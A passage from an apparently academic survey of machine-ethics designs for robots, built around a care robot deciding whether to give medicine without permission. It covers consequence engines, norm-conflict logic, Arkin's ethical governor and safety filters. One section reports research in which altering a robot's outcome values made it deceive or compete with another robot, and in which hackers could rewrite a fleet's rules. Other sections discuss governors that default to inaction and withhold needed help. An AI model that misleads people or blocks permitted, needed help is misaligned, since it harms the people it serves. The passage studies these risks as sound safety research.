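A few dozen test runs cannot establish that a consequence engine will always choose the most ethical option. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* uses model checking, in which a program explores every possible run of a piece of software to check whether a statement is always true. The researchers rewrote the consequence engine for this purpose. They also replaced the physical arena with a five-by-five grid, because a model checker needs a limited number of situations. The robot could reach any square in one step, and each of two "humans" had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole at each step.

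The model checker proved that the robot always reached its destination. It could not prove that nobody ever fell into the hole, because people sometimes fell in when the hole lay between them and the robot, leaving it no safe way to reach them. The researchers did prove the weaker claim that a person did not fall in if the robot believed that the person was in danger and that it had a safe path to them.

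A further calculation showed that one of the "humans" never fell and the other had about a 72% chance of falling. The robot always moved first to the same far corner, which left the hole between it and the second "human". The grid was too crude for the 72% figure to be a reliable estimate for real robots, but the example shows how a seemingly harmless first move can make a later rescue impossible. The engine could not predict this because it simulated only one action at a time.

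The researchers also tested the engine without any grid. They gave it four abstract actions and every combination of four bad outcomes: the person or the robot falling into the hole, and the person or the robot colliding with something. In all 65,536 cases, the engine chose an action that would put the person in the hole only if every other action would too.

This proof covers how the engine chooses among the predictions it receives, so it holds even if those predictions are wrong. If the simulator leaves out the hole, the engine will choose an action that sends someone into it, and that choice will still be correct given the predictions. Bremner and colleagues accept this limit, arguing that in an unpredictable world engineers can prove that a robot acts for the right reasons, but not that it always does the right thing.

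Their version replaces the single score with an ordered series of comparisons, starting with the person's distance from danger. These comparisons are easier for people to follow. They also suit a model checker better, because scores that can take any value create too many cases to explore.

### What a score of outcomes leaves out

The ethical layer evaluates an action by its results. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), Winfield quotes a philosopher who concludes that the robot can take one kind of moral consideration into account. She considers this a weaker claim than that it can choose the right action all things considered.

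In the medicine case, a prediction might show that one dose would relieve the patient's pain with very little risk, but it would not include the fact that the robot lacks permission to give it. A designer could subtract points for acting without permission, much as the 2017 layer subtracts points for disobeying an order. Someone would then have to decide how much pain outweighs the lack of permission, because a simulator cannot determine that.

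### When the same machinery serves harmful ends

A robot that can predict which actions will help a person can also predict which will harm them. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, demonstrated this with a Nao robot that helped a second Nao, standing in for a human, choose the correct one of two buttons. A small change to how the first robot valued outcomes, with the rest of its software unchanged, made it compete with the second or mislead it.

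In the 2016 version of *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield favoured building ethical robots, provided that laws and regulators prevented misuse. By the final version (2018), they had concluded that even strong governance left serious doubts about letting safety-critical robots, such as driverless cars, make ethical decisions.

They describe three ways things could go wrong. A manufacturer might secretly build in behaviour that exploits its customers. They see no technical remedy for this, though standards and the fear of a scandal would discourage it. A user or technician might choose harmful settings, so they recommend that nobody be able to adjust a robot's ethics after it leaves the factory. The most serious danger they see is that hackers might change the rules in a whole fleet at once.

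These protections have drawbacks. Fixed rules cannot adapt to a new patient or ward, and Vanderelst and Winfield had earlier listed such adaptability as an advantage of the ethical layer. They suggest that a robot could guard against hackers by confirming its rules with a secure server and switching off its ethical behaviour if the check failed. In the medicine case, the wireless connection is down, so the care robot would lose its ethical layer on the night its patient needed it, unless it could also verify a copy of the rules stored on board.

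Their argument that ethical robots are especially vulnerable is also open to question. They admit that hackers can attack any robot, but they think a short list of ethical rules makes the attack easier. A short list is also easier to protect and inspect than rules scattered through a large program. And a robot without its ethical rules could still predict what people will do, which the corridor robot needed to do just to avoid collisions. The philosophers Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen concluded in 2009, with qualifications, that people have a moral duty to try to build ethical robots.

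Winfield has remained doubtful. In a June 2025 talk titled *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, he said that no ethical robots were yet in use outside research. There was therefore no record of real misuse or real rescues to compare.

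## Choosing an action when norms conflict

Every option in the medicine case breaks a norm, so predicting the outcomes does not settle what the robot should do. Since it will end up taking one of the options anyway, it needs a way to decide which norm to break.

### Repairing a simple decision rule

Scheutz starts with the simplest rule a robot could have, "in situation S, do A", and revises it each time it fails. For the care robot, S is a patient in pain asking for a painkiller, and A is giving the patient one.

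1. Forbid the action. The designer puts "give medicine without permission" on a list of forbidden actions, and the robot does A only if A is not on the list. The robot now stands still and the patient stays in pain.
2. Forbid doing nothing. The designer adds waiting to the list. The robot must do something else, but that might be forbidden too.
3. Pick the best permitted action. The robot collects every action that is possible and not on the list, then takes the one with the highest utility, a number for how well an action serves its goals. If moving the pillows would help, it moves the pillows.

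This third rule fails if the robot has already moved the pillows and no other available action is permitted. The rule then produces no action, so the robot does nothing, which the list forbids.

Scheutz considers one more fix, which is to ignore the list when it rules out every action and choose the action with the highest utility. In an illustrative example, the problem is that waiting scores well because it saves battery and keeps the robot on schedule.

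| Option | Utility | Moral severity of the violation |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 9 | 5 |
| Give the medicine | 6 | 2 |

When every available action is forbidden, a robot that falls back on utility would wait, leaving someone in severe pain to save power, while one that picks the least severe violation would give the medicine. Scheutz lists how to choose among forbidden actions as an open question, and picking the least severe violation answers it only if the severity assigned to each violation is right.

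The severity of 2 for giving the medicine is correct only if the dose is harmless. Suppose the patient may have taken a painkiller already, and an overdose would have a severity of 50. If p is the probability of an overdose, the expected severity of giving the medicine is 2 + 50p, which exceeds 5 when p is above 6%. Asking the patient about earlier doses could therefore change the choice.

### Adding moral value to utility

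A designer could instead combine both columns into one score, utility minus k times severity, where k is the weight given to morality. Waiting then scores 9 − 5k, and giving the medicine scores 6 − 2k. The two are equal at k = 1, and giving the medicine scores higher for any larger k.

Ordinary costs can still determine whether the robot relieves the patient's pain. If k is 1.5, fetching the medicine scores 3 and waiting scores 1.5, so the robot fetches it. But if a low battery cuts the utility of the trip to the cupboard from 6 to 3, the score for fetching the medicine falls to 0 and the robot waits, even though the patient is in just as much pain.

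Scheutz illustrates this with a robot that might carry a badly wounded person to hospital or only call for help, depending on how much energy the carrying would take. Energy should not decide that, but to prevent it, the designer has to give energy and other ordinary considerations less weight in morally charged situations, even though moral value was added to the score to handle such situations.

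The robot could avoid this problem by comparing the severity of the norm violations first and using utility only to break ties. The battery would then have no influence on the medicine case. But even a trivial difference in severity would outweigh any difference in utility, so the robot might abandon a whole day's work to avoid a slightly rude interruption.

All these rules need numbers, and Scheutz doubts that a robot will have them when it has to choose. The robot may not know how much harm an action would do or to whom, and it may have to act before it can find out. Engineers can work out decisions in advance for a narrow domain, but not for a home, where they can't foresee every situation.

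### Rights that stay out of the sum

Some philosophers object to including certain things in the calculation at all. Scheutz cites Ronald Dworkin's idea that rights trump utility, with the right to life as the example. On this view, the robot should not consider killing a person as an option, regardless of other factors.

The care robot might also have the option of sedating the patient against their will. The patient would sleep through the night, and a careless designer might give this option a severity of 1, which would lead the robot to choose it. A right to refuse treatment would rule out sedation before the robot compared any options. Such a right protects people even when the severities are accurate, because a large enough benefit to others can outweigh any harm to one person when the robot adds them up.

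But rights can conflict too. Scheutz describes a self-driving car with a boy running out in front of it. Braking will not be enough, and the only way to miss him is to swerve into a parked car with someone inside. A filter that removes every option that will probably kill someone removes both braking and swerving, so the set is empty again. The philosopher Lisa Tessman accepts this result, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas*. She holds that some moral requirements are non-negotiable, in that no benefit makes up for breaking them, and that an agent caught between two of them fails whatever it does. She may be right, but the car's software must still select an action.

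A patient can choke on a tablet or a sip of water, so a robot that refused every action with any chance of killing someone could not bring a drink. The designer therefore has to set a number for how likely a death must be before the right not to be killed applies. It seems a reasonable compromise to rule out actions using a short list of rights with thresholds, then choose the least severe violation among the actions that remain. The designer still has to decide what the robot should do when the rights rule out every action.

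### The dilemma in six lines

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation and permission. It writes "it is obligatory that" as O, and → means "if … then". In slightly simplified form, Scheutz and Malle set out the medicine case like this:

1. ¬permission → O ¬give (a rule)
2. pain → O give (a rule)
3. ¬permission (a fact)
4. pain (an observation)
5. O ¬give (from 1 and 3)
6. O give (from 2 and 4)

A robot's norms may imply both that it ought to give the medicine and that it ought not to. These two conclusions contradict each other only given a further principle, such as that no action is both obligatory and forbidden, which most systems of deontic logic include. The principle is needed because the negation of "it ought to give the medicine" is "it is not the case that it ought to", which is weaker than "it ought not to".

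If a robot ought to do two incompatible things, standard deontic logic lets it derive that it ought to do anything at all, including throwing the tablets out of the window. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) calls this normative explosion. The robot's software must therefore block this inference before it tries to resolve the conflict.

The robot must also notice the conflict. The medicine case is what Olson and colleagues call a direct conflict, because both norms concern the same behaviour. In an indirect conflict, obeying one norm entails breaking another, as when the robot can only fetch the tablets by going through a bathroom that a visitor is using. In an intersecting conflict, the behaviours overlap, but neither entails the other. A program that only checked whether the same action was both required and forbidden would find direct conflicts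 but miss the other two kinds.

### Does an impossible duty disappear?

Scheutz and Malle suggest that the robot might resolve the conflict with "ought implies can", a principle usually credited to Kant, under which nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. The robot has a duty to obtain permission, but it cannot do so while the connection is down, so the duty lapses. Scheutz and Malle then let the robot drop the rule against giving medicine without permission as well. Only the duty to relieve pain remains, so the robot hands over the tablet and records its reasoning for the supervisor.

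The last step is unsound. "Ought implies can" releases the robot from trying to reach a supervisor it cannot reach. But the rule in line 1 is a different norm. It forbids giving the medicine without permission, and the robot can obey it by leaving the tablets in the cupboard. Similarly, someone who cannot get a driving licence because the office is closed is still not free to drive without one.

The step would also be dangerous in practice, because if a broken connection cancelled the permission rule, anyone who wanted the tablets could get them by unplugging the router.

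The principle that "ought implies can" removes neither obligation when applied to each separately, because the robot can give the medicine and can also refrain. It cannot do both, but this produces a contradiction only if the logic also assumes agglomeration, by which a duty to do one thing and a duty to do another add up to a duty to do both. The philosopher Bernard Williams rejected agglomeration for this reason. Beirlaen, in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, thinks that goes too far and would make combining duties conditional on "ought implies can". Either way, the logic stays consistent and keeps both duties, but gives the robot no way to choose between them.

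The designer can write the exception into the rule. The philosopher Alan Donagan held that moral rules are absolute but contain unstated conditions that account for apparent exceptions. The designer could state these conditions for the robot: if the supervisor has been unreachable for 30 minutes, the pain is severe, and the patient has had no painkiller for eight hours, the robot may give one standard dose. This resolves the conflict for good reasons, and a doctor can check it in advance, but it covers only the conflicts that somebody thought of.

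### Ranking norms or weighing them

For the other conflicts, the robot needs a general ordering of its norms, most obviously a strict ranking. *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines a "morality chain", in which even a small improvement on a higher norm counts for more than perfect compliance with every norm below it. With two norms, and 0.01 as the smallest improvement that matters, the higher norm gets a weight of 200 and the lower a weight of 1. The paper's 98 simulated dilemmas are meant for agents that learn by trial and error, and standard methods for making such agents safe often failed on them.

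In the medicine case, either ranking gives bad results. A robot that ranks permission above pain relief waits however severe the pain is, while one that ranks pain relief higher gives out medicine without permission even for a mild headache. The philosopher W. D. Ross made the same objection in 1930, arguing that preventing harm usually matters more than keeping a promise, but not if the harm is slight and the promise is important.

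A ranking also doesn't help when one norm conflicts with itself, as when two patients are in equal pain and there is only one dose. Rosen and colleagues acknowledge that their chains cannot represent norms of equal force. Philosophers who deny that real dilemmas exist tend to say that the duty here is to help one or the other. A robot could follow that advice by picking one patient at random. It would then have to stick to its choice, unlike Winfield's robot, which went back and forth between two rescues.

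Ross himself held that each duty carries some weight and that the circumstances determine which one prevails. *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025) defends this as a way to resolve most conflicts, though it notes that people often struggle to override their first reaction by deliberating. Kasenberg and Scheutz built a similar system for a simulated robot vacuum cleaner. The robot has four norms, each a temporal-logic formula with a weight: keep the rooms clean (1), don't interrupt people who are talking (5), don't get damaged (200), and don't injure people or let them be injured (40,000). It may suspend a norm for one time step, with a penalty equal to the norm's weight. Penalties count for 1% less with each step into the future, and the robot looks for the behaviour with the lowest expected total.

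| Situation | Cost of each option | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| A puddle would damage the robot but will dry up in three steps | Wait: 2.97; vacuum: 200 | Waits |
| Broken glass would damage the robot and injure a person who walks in; the robot cannot warn anyone | Leave it for even one step: at least 5,001; vacuum: 200 | Vacuums up the glass |
| The same, but the robot can warn the person, who is on the phone | Interrupt and leave the glass: 103.96; vacuum: 200 | Interrupts the call |

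The last total has two parts. The person has an 80% chance of still being on the phone when the robot arrives one step later, which contributes 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96. Leaving the room dirty forever adds 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100.

This result depends heavily on the discount. If costs shrank by 0.5% per step instead of 1%, the dirty room's cost would be 200 and the total would be about 204. The robot would then vacuum up the glass and damage itself. Kasenberg and Scheutz admit it is debatable whether future wrongs should count for less at all.

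Penalties that build up over time do suit the medicine case. Suppose that pain adds a penalty of 5 for each hour it lasts, and that giving the medicine without permission adds a single penalty of 2. Ignoring the discount, waiting is the lesser violation if the connection will return within 24 minutes, and giving the medicine is better if the outage will last longer. The robot could keep calling for a while, as a sensible carer probably would.

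The method has been shown only in simulation, where the robot knew exactly how likely each event was. It also slows down quickly as norms are added. The robot can keep or suspend each norm at every step, which makes 16 combinations for four norms and over a million for 20. Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest finding shortcuts for identifying which norms are likely to be relevant.

### The Action Manager in DIARC

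In Scheutz's DIARC architecture, the rule for choosing an action when norms conflict runs in the Action Manager, the component that carries out scripts (sequences of actions that lead to a goal). Scheutz and Malle's modified version works as follows.

1. When a script starts, the Action Manager receives a set of forbidden actions, which can differ from one context to another.
2. Before each action, including those inside smaller scripts, it checks whether the action is in the set. If not, it goes ahead.
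3. If the action is in the set, it searches for a permitted alternative. It may ask the task planner for a whole new plan.
4. If it finds none, it consults a moral reasoner, if the robot has one, about whether to override the ban. An override might be right if leaving the action out would be morally worse than performing it.
5. If the moral reasoner recommends an override, the Action Manager performs the action but leaves it in the forbidden set.
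6. Otherwise, the script fails.

Throughout, it records the states the robot passes through and each point where it generated an alternative or considered an override.

In the medicine case, "hand over the tablet" is in the forbidden set. The search for alternatives might identify a call over the landline. If nobody answers, the moral reasoner compares the severities of the violations, 2 and 5, and recommends an override. Handing over a tablet remains forbidden after the override, so a request for a second one goes through the whole procedure again.

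When the script fails, however, the patient gets no medicine, so a robot without a moral reasoner always resolves this dilemma by waiting. The designer should therefore add a fallback action, such as calling an emergency doctor.

The Action Manager looks for alternatives only when an action is forbidden. The simulated "deontic" agent in *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) compares every next action with the alternatives and switches if one leads to a morally better state. This would let a robot avoid a permitted but needlessly rough way of turning the patient over, but it requires a comparison at every step.

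Scheutz and Malle describe the modified Action Manager as a first step and report no trial of it, and the medicine case is a thought experiment. Scheutz and colleagues' 2015 system can detect some violations and consult an ethical reasoner in a dilemma, but they also call it a first attempt. The DIARC robots that Scheutz and colleagues demonstrated in 2022 refused commands, but refusing was enough to keep to their norms. There is much less evidence for the override, which matters most in a dilemma, than for refusal.

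### Why forbidden states are harder to check

Naming a bad result is often easier than listing every action that could lead to it. For example, a single rule can state that the patient must not become dehydrated, but no list could cover every way to let someone go thirsty. Scheutz and Malle therefore extended the Action Manager to accept forbidden states as well as forbidden actions.

The robot can check an action by looking it up in a list, a process that always ends. Checking a state is harder because a harmless-looking state may imply a forbidden one, so the robot has to look for a proof that it does. Suppose the forbidden state is "the patient has taken more than the daily limit of paracetamol", and the script aims for "the patient has taken two tablets and a cold remedy". To prove that the second state implies the first, the robot has to know that the cold remedy contains paracetamol,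 look up the amounts, add them to what the patient took earlier, and compare the total with the limit.

A systematic search will eventually find a proof if one exists, but it may never end if none does, because it can keep deriving new statements from the robot's knowledge. Even a simple rule such as "every moment has a later moment" yields infinitely many. The check can therefore run forever in harmless states, where there is no proof to find, and the robot is in such states most of the time.

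The designer has to limit the search and decide whether an action is forbidden or permitted when its check is unfinished. Forbidding it means the robot will refuse harmless actions whenever the reasoning is slow, while permitting it will let through dangers that take many steps to prove. Scheutz and Malle wrote that it was not yet clear how best to set the limit. Another approach is to restrict what the robot can express to a fixed, finite set of facts, as the plan checkers in the temporal-logic systems do. The check then always ends, but it cannot detect a danger that those facts cannot describe.

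### One action under several principles

People disagree on how to judge actions, which a single scale of severity doesn't account for. *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, by Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, describes a software library for judging the same action under several ethical principles. Its input is a causal model that lists the possible actions, their consequences, what causes what, how good or bad each item is, and what the agent intends. People write these models by hand, though a simulator could supply some of the predicted consequences.

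| Principle | An action is permissible if |
|---|---|
| Utilitarian | No alternative has a higher total value |
| Pareto | No alternative is better in some respect and worse in none |
| Double effect | The act itself is not bad, the agent intends some good and no harm, no harm is the means to the good, and the good outweighs the harm |

In one example, a care robot's client, Mr. Smith, will not exercise. The robot falsely tells him that it will end up in the junkyard unless it manages to motivate him, and the lie works. His false belief counts as −1 and his health as +5. The utilitarian principle requires the lie. The Pareto principle permits both lying and not lying, because each option is better in one respect. The principle of double effect forbids the lie, because Mr. Smith's false belief is the means by which he becomes healthy.

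The same procedure applies to the medicine case, with +5 for relief, −5 for continued pain and −2 for acting without permission. The utilitarian principle permits only giving the medicine, and the Pareto principle permits either option. Under double effect, the answer depends on where the designer puts the −2. If acting without permission is a side effect, double effect permits giving the medicine, because the tablet, not the lack of permission, relieves the pain. If the −2 belongs to the act itself, the act is bad and double effect forbids it. Lindner and colleagues tried both versions for the lie, and it failed double effect either way.

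If the −2 is assigned to the act itself, one principle forbids giving the medicine and another forbids waiting, so a robot that needed every principle to approve would again have no permitted option. Lindner and colleagues suggest that when principles disagree, a robot can show uncertainty, hesitate, and ask people what they think is right. In this case, the only person available is the patient, who has already asked for the painkiller.

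According to a psychological study that Lindner and colleagues cite, the utilitarian and Pareto principles conflict in exactly the cases that people find morally difficult. A robot could use such a conflict to recognise a dilemma early enough to look for other options.

The principles can agree on an action that many people would want a robot to hesitate over. In another example, a boat will sink with everyone aboard unless the crew throws the heaviest person into the sea. All three principles permit throwing him overboard. Double effect permits it because he would drown anyway, and by HERA's definition an action causes a death only if the person would otherwise have lived.

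HERA can also represent a robot that is unsure what people value. In an absurd example from Lindner and colleagues, a robot does not know whether cakes are good or bad, or whether deaths are. It starts by treating the four possible combinations as equally likely. It then observes someone praising a cake and someone condemning a death, and treats each reaction as 80% reliable. The probability it assigns to killing being permissible falls from 50% to 20% under the utilitarian principle, and from 75% to 36% under the Pareto principle. Two observations are very few, but designers would not want the robot in a home while it was still collecting more. This is another reason to fix some prohibitions in advance and let the robot learn only about lesser matters, such as whether a patient minds being woken for a dose.

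Lindner and colleagues put HERA into a robot called IMMANUEL, which talks about dilemmas and explains its verdicts. Their experiments suggest that the robot helped some people become aware of their own moral views. IMMANUEL gives opinions on what someone may do, and the paper reports no trial in which HERA chose a robot's physical actions. HERA's models also leave out who bears each consequence, so they do not show whether an action harms the same person it helps. This matters a good deal when a patient wants a painkiller that might also harm them.

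## Blocking or changing a movement just before it happens

After a robot has chosen an action, software can still block or change it before the commands reach the motors. A check at this point covers every movement, whether it came from a planner, a script or a learned model that nobody can inspect. It can use fresh sensor readings but must finish very quickly.

Designers mostly use two components at this stage. An ethical governor checks the proposed action against written norms and can block it. A safety filter adjusts motor commands to keep the robot within physical limits, such as a minimum distance from people.

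### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan built the first ethical governor in 2009 for a simulated military aircraft. They named it after the governor on a steam engine, which keeps the engine's speed within bounds. In Robohub's *Technical challenges in machine ethics* (2017), Arkin describes it as a component that engineers bolt on to the end of an existing system. It checks only actions that could kill someone.

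1. Assemble the evidence. Software turns sensor data, mission information and the proposed action into statements such as "the target is near a cultural landmark". It does this afresh for each proposed action.
2. Test the prohibitions. Each one is a logical formula built from such statements. If any of them applies, the governor blocks the action.
3. Test the obligations. At least one must call for the action. If none does, the governor blocks it even though nothing forbids it.
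4. Limit the harm. The governor searches for the way of carrying out the action that would harm bystanders least. If even that would do too much harm for the military importance of the target, it blocks the action.

After blocking an action, the governor reports the responsible constraint to the planner, so that the planner or a human commander can look for an alternative.

In one simulated test, the aircraft detected enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery, inside the area where it was allowed to attack. The controller proposed an attack because the researchers had set it to do so for every enemy it identified. The governor blocked the attack because one prohibition protects cultural landmarks, including the cemetery, and the aircraft continued its mission. In another test, the governor changed an attack to spare a hospital and an apartment building, although the attack might still have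 killed people in a nearby taxi.

These demonstrations show that the software applies its rules to the evidence it receives. If the aircraft's map had not included the cemetery, the software would not have applied the prohibition. The researchers assumed that robots would eventually identify targets accurately in war, which is the hardest part of the problem.

Requiring an obligation before a robot may act makes inaction the default. This is sensible for lethal actions but works badly for a care robot. Like SafeGate, a governor would block the painkiller without accounting for the harm of withholding it. If the governor checked every action, the robot could not straighten a blanket unless an obligation called for it. A designer should therefore require an obligation only for a short list of dangerous actions.

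Arkin later adapted the governor for health care. The "intervening" governor monitors a carer and a person with Parkinson's disease, which can stiffen the face so that it shows little emotion. If either person starts shouting or walks out, the robot steps in, so this governor starts actions as well as restricting them. Its rules come from occupational therapy guides. In early 2017 the researchers were testing it with people aged 50 or older, but not yet with Parkinson's patients. Arkin said the hard part was recognising when someone was losing their dignity, so this version also depends on perception.

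Neither governor learns from a bad result. Arkin's architecture leaves that to a separate component, the ethical adaptor.

### How a safety filter limits speed

A governor's yes or no suits a distinct action such as handing over a tablet. For an arm in continuous motion, it is often enough to slow the movement or bend its path. Many safety filters do this with a control barrier function, a number h that is positive while the robot is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. For a minimum distance, h is the current distance minus the minimum. The filter enforces the condition

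dh/dt ≥ −γh

Here dh/dt is how fast h is changing, and the gain γ sets how quickly the robot may use up its remaining margin.

Suppose the arm is 0.8 metres from the patient, the minimum distance is 0.5 metres and the gain is 2 per second. Then h, the distance beyond the minimum, is 0.3 metres, and the filter caps the approach speed at 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 metres per second. At 0.6 metres the cap falls to 0.2 metres per second, and at 0.5 metres it is zero. The filter picks the permitted command closest to the original, so at 0.8 metres it would cut a speed of 1 metre per second to 0.6 but leave 0.4 unchanged.

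The condition also covers movement by the patient. If the patient leans towards the arm at 1 metre per second, the gap closes at that speed even if the arm is still. To reduce the closing speed to 0.6 metres per second, the arm has to back away at 0.4. If a wall behind the arm prevents this, no command meets the condition, and the robot needs a fallback action.

A robot that obeys the condition provably never crosses the limit, as long as it starts on the safe side and always has a permitted command. *Physical AI*, a survey (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), adds that the filter needs an accurate model of how the robot moves and up-to-date measurements. For example, a heavy arm cannot change speed instantly, so a filter that controls motor forces instead of speeds needs a more complicated condition.

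### AEGIS, a filter for learned models

In *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) attached a filter called AEGIS to the vision-language-action model π0.5. A vision-language model uses the instruction and a view of the scene to identify the one obstacle the robot is most likely to hit. Other software finds that obstacle in the camera images and fits an ellipsoid, an egg-shaped surface, around it. A second ellipsoid surrounds the robot's gripper. The filter uses the distance between the two ellipsoids as h.

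The researchers tested AEGIS in 1,600 simulated episodes with obstacles near the target object or in the arm's path.

| | π0.5 alone | π0.5 with AEGIS |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes without a collision | 17.1% | 68.9% |
| Tasks completed, all | 57.8% | 67.5% |
| Tasks completed, long ones only | 54.3% | 46.3% |

The robot completed more tasks overall because it no longer knocked over obstacles that then hid the object it was looking for. Success on long tasks may have dropped because avoiding an obstacle can leave the arm in positions that π0.5 rarely encountered in training, such as unusually high above the table, and the model may then fail to move the arm back.

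The filter's calculation takes only 0.356 milliseconds per step, and it provably keeps the gripper from hitting the obstacle if the ellipsoids fully enclose both. Nearly a third of the episodes still had a collision. Hu and colleagues attribute most of these collisions to perception errors, in which the software picked the wrong obstacle, misplaced it or underestimated its size. The filter also covers only the gripper, so the robot's elbow can still hit things. For a care robot working beside a bed, a designer would have to extend the filter to the whole arm.

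### A slow loop and a fast loop

A vision-language model takes far longer to identify what the robot should avoid than the filter takes to adjust the robot's movement. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026), the usual solution is to run two loops at different speeds. The slow loop interprets the scene and the instruction and sets limits about once a second, and the fast loop enforces those limits about 100 times a second. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 1.4 metres between slow updates but 1.4 centimetres between fast ones, so the fast loop needs its own measurements of where people are. It can rely on the slow loop for things that change less often, such as what the robot is carrying.

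In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when the fast loop lacks current positions. They compared a filter that locates the obstacle only at the start with their system, KNOWS, which locates every object 20 times a second. KNOWS also uses π0.5's internal activity to identify the object the arm is reaching for, so that the filter does not steer the arm away from it. The table gives average collision rates across four groups of simulated tasks.

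| Filter | Collisions when obstacles stay still | Collisions when an obstacle moves |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 76% |
| Obstacle located once | 21% | 71% |
| KNOWS | 27% | 27% |

When the obstacle moved, a filter using old positions was little better than no filter. That filter did slightly better than KNOWS on still obstacles, partly because the simulator gave it exact positions, which no real robot would have. The moving obstacles were slower than the arm, so a running child would be a harder test. KNOWS also takes 49 of the 50 milliseconds available per step, on a workstation with two powerful graphics processors.

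The slow loop can adjust how cautious the fast one is. *Semantically Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vision-Language Models for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes a mobile robot whose filter runs 60 times a second. The robot captures an image 12 times a second for a vision-language model, which estimates how much caution the scene requires. The filter keeps using the previous estimate until a new one arrives. In the arm example, such a model might lower the gain from 2 to 1 for a frail patient, which would halve the speed cap to 0.3 metres per second.

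Some researchers want the fast loop to follow rules in ordinary language directly, but this takes longer. The filter in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) had 50 milliseconds per step. It needs about 43 milliseconds if it hands control to a safe backup controller, but about 220 to find the smallest safe change, because it has to evaluate 200 candidate actions. The second method worked in tests only because the simulator paused while the filter ran. On a physical robot, the designer would have to accept the cruder switch to the backup controller or find a faster method.

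### Permission that expires

Several papers from 2026 argue that a robot should check how old its evidence is before it authorises a movement. Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, gives the example of a warehouse robot driving down an aisle at 1.2 metres per second. The distance it needs to stop safely is

speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × braking rate) + margin

A robot travelling at 1.2 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.25 seconds, braking at 1.6 metres per second squared and a margin of 0.2 metres, needs 0.30 + 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.95 metres to stop. An old map shows a clear aisle, but a pallet blocks the robot's view, and it can confirm that only 0.8 metres are clear. A check on the instruction passes the order to fetch a pallet because the order is harmless, and the speed controller accepts the command because it relies on the map. Only a check on the evidence that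 the aisle is clear would catch the danger. The robot could then slow to 1 metre per second instead of stopping, which would reduce the distance it needs to about 0.76 metres.

KNOWS's results on moving obstacles support Or's argument, though Or reports no experiment. Adding more checks does not solve the problem if they all use the same old data. Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* that a planner, a monitor and a controller can each work as designed while all relying on the same outdated information about the room.

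One remedy is to give every permission an expiry time. Gao and colleagues propose this for the chunks of actions that learned models produce. If a chunk expires before the robot has carried it out, the robot must check it again or switch to a fallback action. *DynaHarness* (2026) gives each command both an expiry time and a maximum number of steps. At every step, the control loop in *Leap-VLA* (2026) measures the age of the slow model's last output. It also doesn't store the robot's own position for reuse, because the stored position would be wrong as soon as the robot moved.

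The expiry time for a piece of evidence should depend on how fast it can become wrong. If the arm has 0.3 metres of margin and a person could approach at 1.4 metres per second, a measurement of that person's position stays valid for about 0.2 seconds. A reading of the label on a medicine box may stay valid for as long as the box remains in the gripper. Giving all evidence a very short expiry time would keep interrupting the robot for no benefit.

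### What distance and speed leave out

A filter that measures only distance and speed applies the same limits to a knife as to a spoon of the same size. The robot can satisfy every limit while moving slowly and smoothly towards the patient with the blade pointing forwards. The filter also cannot check whether the tablet in the gripper is the right one, whether the patient has already had a dose, or whether the supervisor has agreed. In the medicine case, it can stop the glass from hitting the patient's face, but it does not help resolve the dilemma.

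Tsai and colleagues describe some physical dangers that such a filter would also miss. A hot glass can look the same as a cold one, so a robot with only cameras may hand it to someone. In another example, a robot moves a desk lamp whose cord has caught on the handle of a glass pitcher. The arm never comes near the pitcher, but the cord pulls it off the table.

The slow loop can supply some of this missing information. Tsai and colleagues cite experiments in which a filter constrained an arm differently when the arm carried a cup of water than when it carried a dry sponge. A designer could likewise make the robot point a knife away from people and carry it more slowly. But if the slow loop misclassifies the knife as a spoon, the fast loop will enforce the limits for a spoon.

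Handovers cause a further difficulty, because the robot has to come close to the person. A filter with a fixed minimum distance of 0.5 metres would never let it deliver the tablet. KNOWS avoids the same problem with objects by not treating the target as an obstacle. If a care robot used this method while reaching for the patient's hand, it might stop protecting the person it was about to touch. It would be better to keep the patient protected and replace the distance limit with limits on speed and force during the handover.

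### When stopping does harm

Governors and filters often stop the robot as a fallback, and KNOWS makes an emergency stop whenever it finds no safe command. But a sudden stop can hurt someone, as in Scheutz's warehouse example.

A robot is harder to stop safely when it is carrying a load. Tsai and colleagues cite a test in which an arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds, tilting the water by 22.3 degrees and spilling it. When the controller accounted for the water's movement, the tilt was only 5.3 degrees, but stopping took 0.87 seconds. In the extra 0.14 seconds, someone walking towards the arm would come about 20 centimetres closer. The robot can avoid both a spill and a collision only if it starts to brake earlier. The test covered one movement of a fixed arm, so the figures would differ for a robot on wheels.

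Cutting the power to stop a robot arm can cause harm, because the arm may drop what it is holding. This is unacceptable if it is supporting a patient. Gao and colleagues explain that a safety standard for machinery distinguishes three categories of stop. Category 0 cuts the power at once, category 1 brakes under control and then cuts the power, and category 2 brakes but leaves the power on.

A robot on two legs also needs power to stay upright. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) therefore defines the safe state as standing still and balanced. The robot may not move again until an operator resets it. This rule is sensible in a factory, but in a private home at night it could leave a patient without help until morning.

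A humanoid's ability to stop safely also depends on what it is doing at that moment. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) trains a neural network in simulation to predict whether the robot would stay safe if someone pressed the emergency stop now. A designer could use this prediction to keep the robot out of positions from which it cannot stop safely.

### Choosing a fallback action

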